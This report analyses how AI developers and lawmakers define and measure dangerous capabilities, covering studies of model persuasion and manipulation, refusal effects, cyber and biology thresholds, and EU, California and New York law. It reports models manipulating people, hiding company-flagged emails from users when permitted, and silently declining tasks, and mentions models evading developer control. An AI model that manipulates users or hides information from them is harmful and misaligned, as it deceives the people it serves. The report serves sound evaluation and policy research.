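Dementaviciute and colleagues separate manipulation, which works covertly, from rational persuasion, which openly gives people arguments and evidence. They classified five of the eight reliable tests as rational persuasion and three as manipulation.

| Test | What the model has to do | Type | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a claim about a social or political issue | Rational | 0.90 |
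| Rationale | Justify choosing one argument over another | Rational | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Talk a simulated person into eating less meat | Rational | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a human's text more persuasive | Rational | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant listener into a harmless request | Rational | 0.50 |
| MakeMeSay | Get the listener to say a codeword without noticing | Manipulation | 0.58 |
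| MakeMePay | Play a con artist and obtain money | Manipulation | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Write misleading evidence for a false answer | Manipulation | −0.57 |

The rational tests correlated moderately with one another, at 0.56 on average. The manipulation tests barely correlated with one another (0.03) or with the rational tests (0.06). The overall average is so low largely because more than half of the 28 possible pairs combine a rational test with a manipulation test.

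This split is only suggestive. The 0.03 figure comes from just three pairs of tests, and the split was one of eighteen ways of grouping the tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues tried. The split looked better than chance on its own (p = 0.036) but not after they corrected for the other seventeen (p = 0.39). The classification of some tests is also debatable. Benign Request, for example, offers the model fifteen manipulative tactics but does not require it to use them.

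### Ability and willingness

Some models refused to manipulate, and the main analysis scored each refusal as zero. When Dementaviciute and colleagues left out refused and empty attempts, the average correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.34. Most of the rise came from Claude Fable 5.1, which had refused every codeword game. Nearly all the rest came from MakeMePay, where Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B had refused almost every time.

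A model can also decline without saying so. On the False Claim test, GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever refused outright, but it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it in 64% of its paragraphs. Counting both kinds of refusal, models declined to write between 12% and 84% of their paragraphs as asked, and the models that declined most tended to score lowest.

The ranking changed greatly when the researchers counted only paragraphs that supported the false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol then succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63%. The test's average correlation with the other reliable tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38. The original scores therefore mixed how often a model tried to support the false claim with how often it succeeded when it tried.

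GPT-5.6 Sol tried 36% of the time and succeeded in 91% of those attempts, which gives an overall score of about 33%. A model that tried 88% of the time and succeeded at the median rate would score about 55%, despite being much less persuasive when it tried. On Harding and Sharadin's account of capability, refusals are not failures, so the 91% would be the better measure. A company that wants to know what its customers can do with the released model would want the 33%.

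However, the 91% may overstate GPT-5.6 Sol's ability, because the model supported only about a third of the false claims, and those may have been the easiest to defend. A fairer comparison would score every model on the same claims, which requires versions of the models that do not decline to support any of them.

General capability also explains part of the pattern. Dementaviciute and colleagues measured it with two benchmarks, one for knowledge and reasoning and one for following instructions. Adjusting for it lowered the average correlation between the persuasion tests from 0.25 to 0.15. The correlation between Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat fell from 0.56 to about zero, but the one between False Claim and Reduce Meat rose from −0.11 to 0.39. The more capable models had declined more of the false claims, which had hidden some agreement between the two tests.

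### How often models manipulate

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, found even less agreement between tasks. They ranked six models in five settings by how much each model manipulated when its instructions allowed it. The settings included a bargaining game in which models could exaggerate their needs and a sales conversation in which they could hide a product's defects. The average rank correlation between settings was 0.055, and the model that manipulated most in a debate manipulated least in the sales conversation.

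These results mostly show how often models manipulate, not how well they could. The sales test, for instance, counts misleading answers to a scripted buyer, whether or not a real buyer would believe them. The debate test, by contrast, counts shifts in the beliefs of a jury of AI models. The results also cover only six models, and two unrelated rankings of six will often correlate at 0.4 or more, positively or negatively.

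In a sixth setting, scores may depend very little on ability. Zaman and colleagues gave models an inbox to sort and a hint from the company to hide messages on a certain topic from the user. When permitted to hide them, Llama 3.3 70B misfiled those messages 72 percentage points more often than others. In almost every condition, Claude Opus 4.7 showed no such gap. Misfiling an email takes hardly any skill, so the difference between these models must come mostly from willingness.

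*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also measured models' tendency to manipulate, using simulated conversations with 13 models. The four models with the highest manipulation scores were all among the five with the highest general capability scores. The other model in that top five, GPT-5.4, manipulated much less, so a highly capable model need not have a strong tendency to manipulate.

### Manipulating people

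Simulated listeners may not respond as people do. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They measured how often the model used manipulative tactics (propensity) separately from how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour (efficacy).

Participants discussed a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one side. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by giving up part of a bonus.

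The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations, where 30.3% of the model's responses were manipulative when it was instructed to manipulate and 8.8% when it was not. Yet the two conditions did not differ significantly in how many people changed their beliefs or acted, so counting tactics is a poor substitute for measuring their effect. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less change, though the model may have used them more on people who were already resisting. The instructions did have some effect on other topics, strengthening more people's existing views in finance and reversing more people's views in health.

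Compared with the cards, the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. This does not show that persuading people about money and about health are different abilities, because the health cards were unusually persuasive, which left the model less room to do better. The study also tested only one model, and researchers would have to test several to find out whether the same models are best in both domains.

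### What makes models persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared 19 models in political conversations with 76,977 people in the UK. Training a model with ten times as much computing power raised its effect on people's opinions by about 1.6 percentage points. Yet two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because their later training differed.

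The team also increased persuasiveness directly. They trained a second model to predict which of at least twelve possible replies would change a person's mind most, then sent that reply. This raised a small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat one version of the much larger GPT-4o. Persuasiveness can therefore improve without a matching improvement in general capability, which supports treating it as a partly separate skill.

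Persuasive skill may consist largely of supplying information. Models prompted to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models prompted only to be as persuasive as possible. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by limiting models to human speed and message length. Unrestricted models had changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, including four world champions. Under the limits, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. That figure compares group averages,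 so it does not show how much claims explain why one person changes their mind and another does not.

When the researchers asked again five to ten months later, the AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Tests of immediate and lasting opinion therefore give very different estimates of how persuasive a model is, even when the conversation and the question are the same.

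### Changing minds and getting people to act

Information seems to matter less when the aim is action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Of the eight persuasion strategies tested in that experiment, the one that emphasised facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures. The correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing was only 0.05 across fifteen combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second.

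Refusals probably don't explain this gap, since the petitions were ordinary campaigns on subjects such as animal welfare. But with only fifteen combinations, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The eight strategies also differed little in their effect on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, which makes any relationship hard to detect. There is better evidence that attitude change and signing are different effects. People's reports of how much they had learned closely tracked changes in attitude (r = 0.87 in the first experiment) but not signing (r = −0.15). The conversations also changed attitudes most among people who had not supported the cause, but increased signing most among those who already did.

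### One ability or several

Refusals and poor tests could be hiding a single ability to persuade. The False Claim results support this reading, because most of that test's disagreement with the others disappeared once the researchers counted only real attempts. But its correlation of 0.38 with the other tests is still below the 0.56 among rational tests, and nobody has rescored the other two manipulation tests this way.

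Alternatively, "persuasion" may cover several abilities. The petition experiments support this reading, and so does one result from the Reduce Meat test, which used one simulated person who was easy to persuade and one who was hard to persuade. Models that did better with one tended to do somewhat worse with the other (a correlation of −0.30), though each simulated person had only 40 conversations with each model. So far, changing opinions by argument looks like one ability, closely tied to general capability and to how much information a model supplies. Getting people to act probably draws on something else as well. The evidence on manipulation does not yet favour either reading.

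*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a decisive experiment. A version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed discussed conspiracy theories with 1,092 people who were unsure about them. Arguing for a theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The difference was not statistically significant, so on average this model was about as good at misleading people as at correcting them.

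Later, the same team asked four newer models to promote conspiracy theories with their normal safeguards in place. GPT-5.2 complied only 21% of the time, and people who talked to it ended up believing the theories less. A developer could mistake that result for a lack of ability. The other three models mostly complied. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief most and Gemini 3 Pro least, but the order was reversed when the three models argued against the theories. With only three models and overlapping margins of error, these results cannot establish whether the two tasks need different abilities.

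Settling the question would take many models without refusal training, several tests of each kind, and human listeners. Developers can test their own models before the final safety training. Outsiders would have to remove the safeguards, which could in principle change how persuasive a model is. Costello and colleagues found little sign of this, since standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points and the altered version by 13.6. The experiment would also be feasible for a large team. Costello and colleagues' groups of about 550 people gave margins of error of two points or less. Testing fifteen models on six tests with groups of that size would take about 49,500 conversations, which is fewer than the number of participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' political study.

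The tests would have to be harmless, such as codeword games or false claims that researchers correct afterwards. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, the correction left people believing the conspiracy theory less than they had at the start. If the manipulation tests then ranked models similarly to one another and to tests of rational persuasion, they would all be measuring a shared ability that refusals had obscured. If that agreement vanished after an adjustment for general capability, the shared ability would be general capability rather than persuasion. If reliable tests on people still ranked the models differently, a developer would need a separate test for each kind of persuasion it was worried about.

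## What follows for thresholds and evaluation batteries

Developers do not all track the same dangerous capabilities. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks in April 2025. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list, meaning the misuse of a model to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Both companies were assessing similar models, so they probably differ in which harms they count.

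OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was still applying in August 2026, has five criteria for a tracked category. There must be an identifiable, plausible path from advanced AI to the harm. Evaluators must be able to find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm. The harm must be severe, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning that people could not cause it in the same way with tools like those available in 2021. Finally, it must either be felt immediately or have no feasible remedy. A category can meet all five criteria even if the tasks in it share no skill.

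OpenAI does not specify which criterion persuasion fails, saying only that the risks do not fit and that many of them need society-wide solutions. Severity and immediacy are the most likely ones, since a campaign of false claims could do great damage slowly, in ways that are hard to count in deaths or dollars. Models could therefore become much more persuasive without OpenAI having to track persuasion, unless someone showed how it could cause harm that meets the criteria.

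Nuclear weapons clearly pass the test of severity, but OpenAI moved them to a list of areas for further research because nobody can fully study their development outside classified settings, and because fissile material and special equipment are hard to get. So a category can also move to that list because the company cannot test for it. Differences between abilities did influence one change, when OpenAI split an older category, model autonomy, into three, partly because the parts needed different evaluations.

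A company may have more than one definition of severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document tied to legal requirements, notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. A looser definition could bring persuasion back into scope even if the models don't change.

### What the thresholds name

A threshold can specify an ability, an actor, a baseline and a harm. The table below sorts the wording of eight misuse thresholds into these four parts. Meta's wording comes from its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses an open-weight model for writing and reasoning about code.

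| Threshold | Ability | Actor | Baseline or defences | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Giving meaningful help | A novice with a basic technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Creation of a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | Enabling the development of a new threat, or making a threat without human help | An expert, or nobody | None | A highly dangerous new threat, or a regulated one |
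| OpenAI, cyber, High | Automating whole operations, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | None | Existing bottlenecks; "reasonably hardened" targets | Cyber operations on a larger scale |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws, or devising and carrying out new kinds of attack | None | Hardened targets | None |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Automating a break-in from start to finish | None | A company network protected by best practice | Compromise of the network |
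| Meta, Cyber 2 | Automating the discovery and exploitation of critical unknown flaws | None | Popular, well-secured software; the speed of repairs | None |
| Meta, CB1 | None | People with low or moderate skill | None | Spread of medium-impact biological and chemical weapons |
| Meta, CB2 | None | People with high skill | None | Spread of high-impact biological weapons |

Nearly all the biology thresholds name an actor, but none of the cyber thresholds do. In biology, both companies worry mainly about what a person could do with a model's help, while in cyber they worry about what a model could do by itself. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post from 2025, objects that AI might massively boost human hackers before it automates their work, and that OpenAI's High threshold for cyber could miss this. The objection is fair, although the threshold covers removing bottlenecks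 to larger operations "including by" automating those operations, which leaves some room to count help to people.

At the other extreme, Meta's two biology outcomes, as Meta summarises them, specify an actor and a harm but no ability, so evaluators must work out which skills to test. Evaluators have a similar job with Google DeepMind's 2025 cyber threshold, which Anterola and colleagues classed as a threshold on added expected harm.

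In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached its Critical threshold for cyber. *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had, because with the right tools and access it could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This explanation describes what the model can do and does not estimate how many people might be hurt.

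A model can reach the threshold with uneven skills because it only has to meet one of two alternative criteria. GPT-6 Astra, the released model, succeeded at only about half of Irregular's evasion tasks. That result would have lowered an average score across cyber skills, but it did not count against the model under the threshold.

### Thresholds that move while the model stays the same

Meta's Cyber 2 applies only if a model can exploit flaws "before defenders can find and patch them". Suppose a model takes three days to find and exploit a flaw, and software companies take a week to find and repair it. The model meets that part of the definition. If the companies then use AI to cut their time to one day, the model no longer meets it, even though its abilities haven't changed. The word "hardened" in OpenAI's thresholds has a weaker version of the same problem, because what counts as hardened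 changes as defences improve.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes thresholds on capability from thresholds on risk. A risk threshold directly limits the probability of a given amount of harm. For example, a model might be allowed to raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage by no more than a certain number of percentage points. Other industries have used such limits for decades. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

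The two kinds of threshold can work together. Koessler and colleagues propose that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then map the paths from a model's capabilities to harm, and finally look for the capability level at which the risk would become too high.

Suppose that 20 gangs a year attempt a certain attack. Each has a 10% chance of success at the hardest step and a 20% chance of getting through all the others, so if these are independent, the overall chance is 2%. A regulator will accept at most 0.2 extra successful attacks a year. If b is a gang's chance at the hardest step when it uses the model, the limit is:

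20 × (0.2b − 0.02) ≤ 0.2, so b ≤ 0.15

The capability threshold is therefore a 15% success rate at the hardest step. If better defences halve the chance of getting through the other steps, the threshold rises to 20%. A model that raises success at the hardest step to 18% would exceed the first threshold but not the second. If the defences stayed the same but the number of gangs doubled, the threshold would fall to 12.5%, and a model that raises success to 14% would no longer be acceptable.

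A real company would not know the number of gangs or their chances at each step nearly this precisely. This is why Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to release. They also warn that companies would have an incentive to produce low risk estimates. They support risk thresholds mainly because these concern what society cares about. Risk thresholds can also use the same units for cyber and biology, such as expected deaths, so a company can check whether it is being much stricter about one than the other.

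In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The policies' thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable", with no measurable conditions.

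A capability threshold derived from risk needs a date and a list of assumptions about attackers and defences. If an assumption no longer holds, the company can publish a new threshold and explain why. Without the list, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company revised the threshold because circumstances changed or because it changed its mind.

### Beam and the rising baseline

A threshold can also move because a competitor releases a model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) applies what the company calls a marginal risk framework to Beam, its first open-weight model. Reflection rated Beam "Limited" for biological, chemical and cyber misuse, which means that the model does not materially shift the balance between attack and defence, or materially add to existing threats, relative to comparable open-weight models.

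For biology, Reflection compared Beam with twelve other open-weight models. The model answers questions in the first four tests below and works on a task with software tools in the last two. The human figures are reference scores for experts, some of whom answered only questions in their own fields.

| Test | Beam's score | Beam's rank out of 13 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 48.5% | 8th | 33% |
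| Advanced biology problems | 37.9% | 8th | 14% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 52% | Joint 3rd | 21.1% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 61% | 1st | 31% |
| Designing DNA fragments | 82.1% | 11th | Not given |
| Evading checks on DNA orders | 27.9% | 11th | Not given |

Beam came first on the test of human pathogens, which covers organisms that biosecurity experts chose for their possible use in weapons. It beat the next model, GLM-5.2, by only 0.3 percentage points, so it added almost nothing to what competing models could already do. But it scored about twice as high as human experts. A developer could accurately cite the small lead over GLM-5.2 to argue for release, or the large lead over experts to argue for caution.

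Reflection also ran a small trial in which people without a science background had five hours to plan, on paper, how to reconstruct a historical pandemic flu virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a competing model. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but one person earned 56 of the Kimi K3 group's 66 points. Nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, as did eight of the ten Kimi K3 users.

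Reflection concludes from this that neither model offers novices material uplift. Measuring uplift normally requires a group without AI, which the trial lacked. This matters less than usual because, if scores cannot fall below zero, Beam can have added at most 0.4 points to its group's average. The small sample is a bigger problem. If one participant in a group of ten makes some progress, the true share of novices who would do so could plausibly be as high as 45%. The trial is better evidence for the narrower claim that Beam did not help novices much more than Kimi K3 would have.

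The known weakness of judging by marginal risk is that each release raises the baseline for the next, and the baseline appears to have been rising. On the test of human pathogens, the best of three comparison models in Meta's report scored 48.1%, while the weakest of the thirteen models in Reflection's scored 48.3%. The scores are only roughly comparable because the two companies may have used different versions of the test, but a model that led Meta's comparison could have come last in Reflection's. Four releases could raise the top score from 48% to 61%, each improving on the previous best model by about three points, and all four developers could say that they had added little.

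These figures do not show that judging models by marginal risk caused the rise, because the same companies might have released the same models anyway. Withholding Beam would also not have removed existing copies of GLM-5.2. But judging each release separately leaves nobody responsible for the total risk. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

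OpenAI measures novices in biology against a fixed baseline of the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's release cannot lower the capability level OpenAI assigns. But if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, OpenAI may relax its own safeguard requirements, provided that this does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Relaxing safeguards openly is better than letting the capability rating change over time, since outsiders can see what has changed, though the least careful developer still influences how careful the others have to be.

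Developers could report a model's distance from both a fixed baseline and the best model already available. The first figure would show how much the industry has progressed, and the second would show what one release adds.

### Tests that stand in for an attack

Once a company has a threshold, it needs tests that show whether a model has reached it. Meta concluded that the Code World Model was unlikely to add to the risk of any of the company's four outcomes, though the evidence was better for cyber than for biology.

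For cyber, Meta used a knowledge test and three sets of practical challenges. In one set, four models each had ten attempts to break into each of ten practice machines. No model took over any machine, even though a model that failed a step was given the result of that step and could move on to the next. Cyber 1 describes automated attacks on a full company network, so failure at necessary steps supports Meta's conclusion. But the models had only basic tools and 15 minutes per attempt, and Meta acknowledges that none of its tests reproduced such a network.

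The biology tests covered knowledge and experimental design. Meta worked with outside experts who identified laboratory procedures that an attacker might need, replaced the dangerous organisms with safer ones that have similar properties, and wrote questions about the procedures. The procedures ran from obtaining an organism to producing and storing it, so Meta chose what to test based on harm. But nearly all the tests were multiple-choice, and no one attempted a task with the model's help, even though CB1 is about people with low or moderate skill.

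The question format can also affect scores considerably. The Code World Model scored 69.5% on 200 of these questions with one correct answer, but 28.7% on 100 where several answers could be correct. With a pass mark of 50%, it would have passed one version and failed the other, although Meta treats them as one test.

Meta argues that the Code World Model adds no further risk of CB1 or CB2 by comparing it with other models rather than relying on its absolute scores. The model performed about as well as human experts on virology and human pathogens, but mostly scored no higher than the three already available models it was compared with. Meta's conclusion follows only if untested abilities rise and fall with the tested ones, as the ability-based view predicts.

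Ren and colleagues found that tests of hazardous knowledge closely track general capability, which supports Meta's inference for knowledge. The results for Beam, Reflection's model, are a reason not to extend that inference much further. Beam came first on the human-pathogen test but eleventh on two other biology tests, including one on designing DNA fragments. A developer that had run only the pathogen test or only the fragment test would have misjudged how Beam would do on the other.

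Averaging would also have hidden this. Beam's mean rank across the six tests is 7th out of 13, a middling position that describes none of the six results well. As with the attack that had one weak step, how much a model helps depends on whether it is strong where the actor is weak. A novice might gain a lot from Beam's knowledge of pathogens. An expert who already has that knowledge and needs help with software might do better with almost any of the other models.

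The number of attempts also matters. On evading checks on DNA orders, Beam ranked eleventh on average, but fifth when Reflection counted only the best of Beam's three attempts at each task. The best-of-three ranking would be the relevant one if an actor could tell which attempt had worked.

To support its chemical rating, Reflection cites outside assessments but reports only one capability test, the chemistry part of WMDP. Beam scored 62.4% on it, and the thirteen models ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. The test is a limited proxy because multiple-choice questions cannot show whether a model can help someone obtain materials or rescue a failed procedure, and those steps may well be the bottlenecks.

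A battery can still be fairly small. A developer can argue that a model is below a threshold by showing that the actor, even with the model's help, fails at a step that every route to the harm requires. If no such step exists, the developer has to test each route separately. To argue that a model is above a threshold, the developer needs evidence about the whole chain of steps.

OpenAI's approach partly reflects this. Its biology tests cover five stages, from having the idea to releasing the agent. Automated tests come first, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. If the results are unclear, the company can order slower studies, including laboratory trials. A group of senior staff then weighs all the evidence without using a formula to combine the scores. That avoids a misleading average, but outsiders cannot predict the decision from the results.

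### Whether refusal is part of a capability

A battery also has to account for refusals. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat refusal as part of the capability. They define dangerous capability as a model's ability to move an attacker along a path from access to harm, and they measure three stages of that path: the model's knowledge, its resistance to a persistent attacker, and how usable its harmful answers are.

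Jin and colleagues tested twelve commercial models on chemistry and biology, using 3,773 multiple-choice questions, 298 five-round conversations and 200 open-ended requests. They report the results as a profile and do not add the scores together, because the scores have different units and a high score means more danger on some measures and less on others. The profile showed that Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost identical knowledge scores but differed by 30 points on a 100-point scale of how well they resisted an attacker.

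For the third stage, Jin and colleagues calculate an expected harm:

expected harm = (1 − share of requests withheld) × average severity of the answers given

GPT-3.5-Turbo answered every request with an average severity of 69.6, so its expected harm was also 69.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro withheld 10.5% of answers, but those it gave averaged 77.1, so its expected harm was 69.0. The two scores are nearly equal, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers were more useful when it gave them.

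The severity scores look doubtful. GPT-3.5-Turbo, from 2023, scored only about three points lower than GPT-5.5, although it got 44% of the chemistry questions right and GPT-5.5 got 79.5%. A measure of practical help to an attacker ought to separate the two models by more. The scores came from another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, which rated answers 18 points higher on average than three human experts did. Jin and colleagues therefore use the scores only to rank models. GPT-4o-mini may have partly rewarded answers for looking complete.

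Claude Opus 4.5 withheld 23% of answers to the open-ended requests. It refused in words 3.5% of the time and returned empty replies the other 19.5%, which Jin and colleagues attribute mainly to filters between the model and the user. When they counted empty replies as safe, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest expected harm of the twelve models, at 58.3. The figure rose to 73.0 when they instead assumed that the model would have answered those requests as harmfully as the others. A company can quickly change or remove such a filter without changing the model.

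A more basic reason to keep refusal out of a capability threshold is that the threshold is meant to show developers when safeguards are necessary, and training a model to refuse is one of those safeguards. If refusals lowered the capability score, a model trained to refuse could fall below the threshold and appear to need no safeguards, including that training. OpenAI avoids this by testing versions of its models that rarely refuse, then assessing the safeguards separately. Harding and Sharadin's account of capability supports the same choice.

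Refusal matters even less for open-weight models, since users can train it away. OpenAI suggests that evaluators should try such training themselves when a company plans to release a model's weights. Meta did not do this for the Code World Model because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. But if even one expert removes the refusals and shares the altered model, people without that expertise can use it too.

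Refusals can also distort comparisons between models. On a Reflection test of conversations about biological weapons, Beam declined or redirected 83.3% of harmful requests, compared with 63.0% for Kimi K3. Some of Beam's lower score in the flu trial could therefore reflect refusals that a determined user could remove. In such a comparison, a model looks safer when it refuses and more dangerous when its competitors refuse, because their refusals lower the baseline.

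Refusal belongs in an estimate of what strangers can do with a particular service today. Jin and colleagues' profile is useful for that, and a company choosing between two services would want to see all of it. The estimate would have to change whenever the filters did, and it would measure risk rather than capability.

### Paths that no threat model contains

The conclusions so far favour starting from harm, because a threat model determines which steps to test and how to combine the results. People who prefer ability-based definitions can fairly reply that a threat model contains only the attacks somebody has thought of. This limit is explicit in OpenAI's first criterion, which requires someone to have identified a causal path to severe harm before OpenAI can track a category. Koessler and colleagues accept that mapping all such paths is extremely difficult for a general-purpose technology.

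Companies have done little to make up for this. Most of the twelve policies that Stelling and colleagues examined scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks. These policies concentrate on categories chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and define no process for noticing a new one.

The same blind spot can affect the marking of a single test. When Reflection tested models on evading DNA checks, the marking guide covered certain strategies. Beam often proposed others and received little or no credit. Its proposals may have been bad, and it often failed with the covered strategies too. But under a guide based on known strategies, a new one that worked would also get a low mark unless someone checked it separately.

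Broad tests of ability, such as long-term planning, noticing and repairing mistakes, or using unfamiliar software, could show a sudden improvement before anyone had worked out what a criminal might do with it. They might catch a case like Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits, which Anthropic says it did not aim for. OpenAI already has a rule of this type, which requires it to repeat its tests on a minor update that brings an unexpectedly large increase in capability.

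Broad tests cannot replace the others, because they don't measure how much harm an improvement could lead to. Almost every new model improves on some of them, so a developer that added safeguards each time would be adding them constantly, mostly for no reason. It would be more practical for the developer to do new threat modelling after a large, unexpected jump, ideally with people who did not write the original threat models. If they find a new path to severe harm, the developer can add tests for the bottlenecks in that path and set a threshold. If they find none, it should keep the results, because a later change in defences, or in what attackers can buy, might open one.

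## What follows for law and regulation

Unlike a company, which can revise its thresholds whenever it likes, a legislature has to choose words that a court can apply years later to models nobody has built yet. Most of the laws written so far name a harm and leave developers to work out which abilities could lead to it, which avoids a straight choice between harm-based and ability-based definitions. To decide which developers have duties, these laws often use the amount of computing power that went into training, which is neither a harm nor an ability.

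### Four legal definitions

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Read literally, this definition compares a model with its competitors, so a model could stop qualifying when better ones appear, even if its own abilities haven't changed. The Act's 2024 text also presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

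*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet these duties. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

The Code lists risks separately from their possible sources. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The sources include fourteen model capabilities, from offensive cyber to using software tools and processing images, as well as factors outside the model, such as the balance between attack and defence. If software companies repaired every flaw that a model could find, a signatory could lower its estimate of the risk without changing its description of the model. The separation is incomplete because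 "offensive cyber" and "CBRN" appear among the capabilities as well as the risks. Signatories still have to work out which skills these two terms cover.

Signatories must define measurable tiers for the four named risks, based on what a model can do. They may release the model only if they judge the risk acceptable. Harm therefore determines what they test for and how they act on the results, while the tiers measure ability. OpenAI has signed, so it has committed to assessing harmful manipulation even though it dropped persuasion from its own list.

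One exemption in the Code treats capability as a single quantity. Signatories need not protect a model's weights from theft if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. But Beam, Reflection's open-weight model, ranked first of thirteen on one biology test and eleventh on another. A closed model could be inferior to Beam on the first test and superior on the second, and the exemption does not specify which test counts.

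California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, starts from the harm. In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

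- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as theft or extortion, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Like OpenAI's and Meta's thresholds, the definition covers a model that only helps a person cause biological harm, but apparently not one that only helps a person carry out a cyberattack. If a gang used a model to write its software but ran the attack itself, the case would seem to fall outside the definition, even if the attack shut down many hospitals. The definition covers persuasion only as "theft by false pretense", so a model that carried out a billion-dollar fraud by itself could count, but one that swung an election would not.

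Californian law sets a far lower threshold of harm than OpenAI's framework, so a risk could be catastrophic under the law but not severe enough to meet OpenAI's severity criterion for a tracked category.

SB 53 assigns duties by training compute and revenue, not by either definition of dangerous capability. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duty applies only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but they choose where to set those thresholds.

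New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines catastrophic risk in almost the same words as California's SB 53 and sets the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. The differences are mostly procedural. For example, developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California.

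The US executive order of October 2023 combined ability and harm in one definition. According to Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), a "dual-use foundation model" had at least tens of billions of parameters and showed, or "could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition therefore required an ability, high performance, but only at tasks selected for the harm they could cause. Because it covered models that could be easily modified, a developer could not avoid it by adding refusals that users could easily train away.

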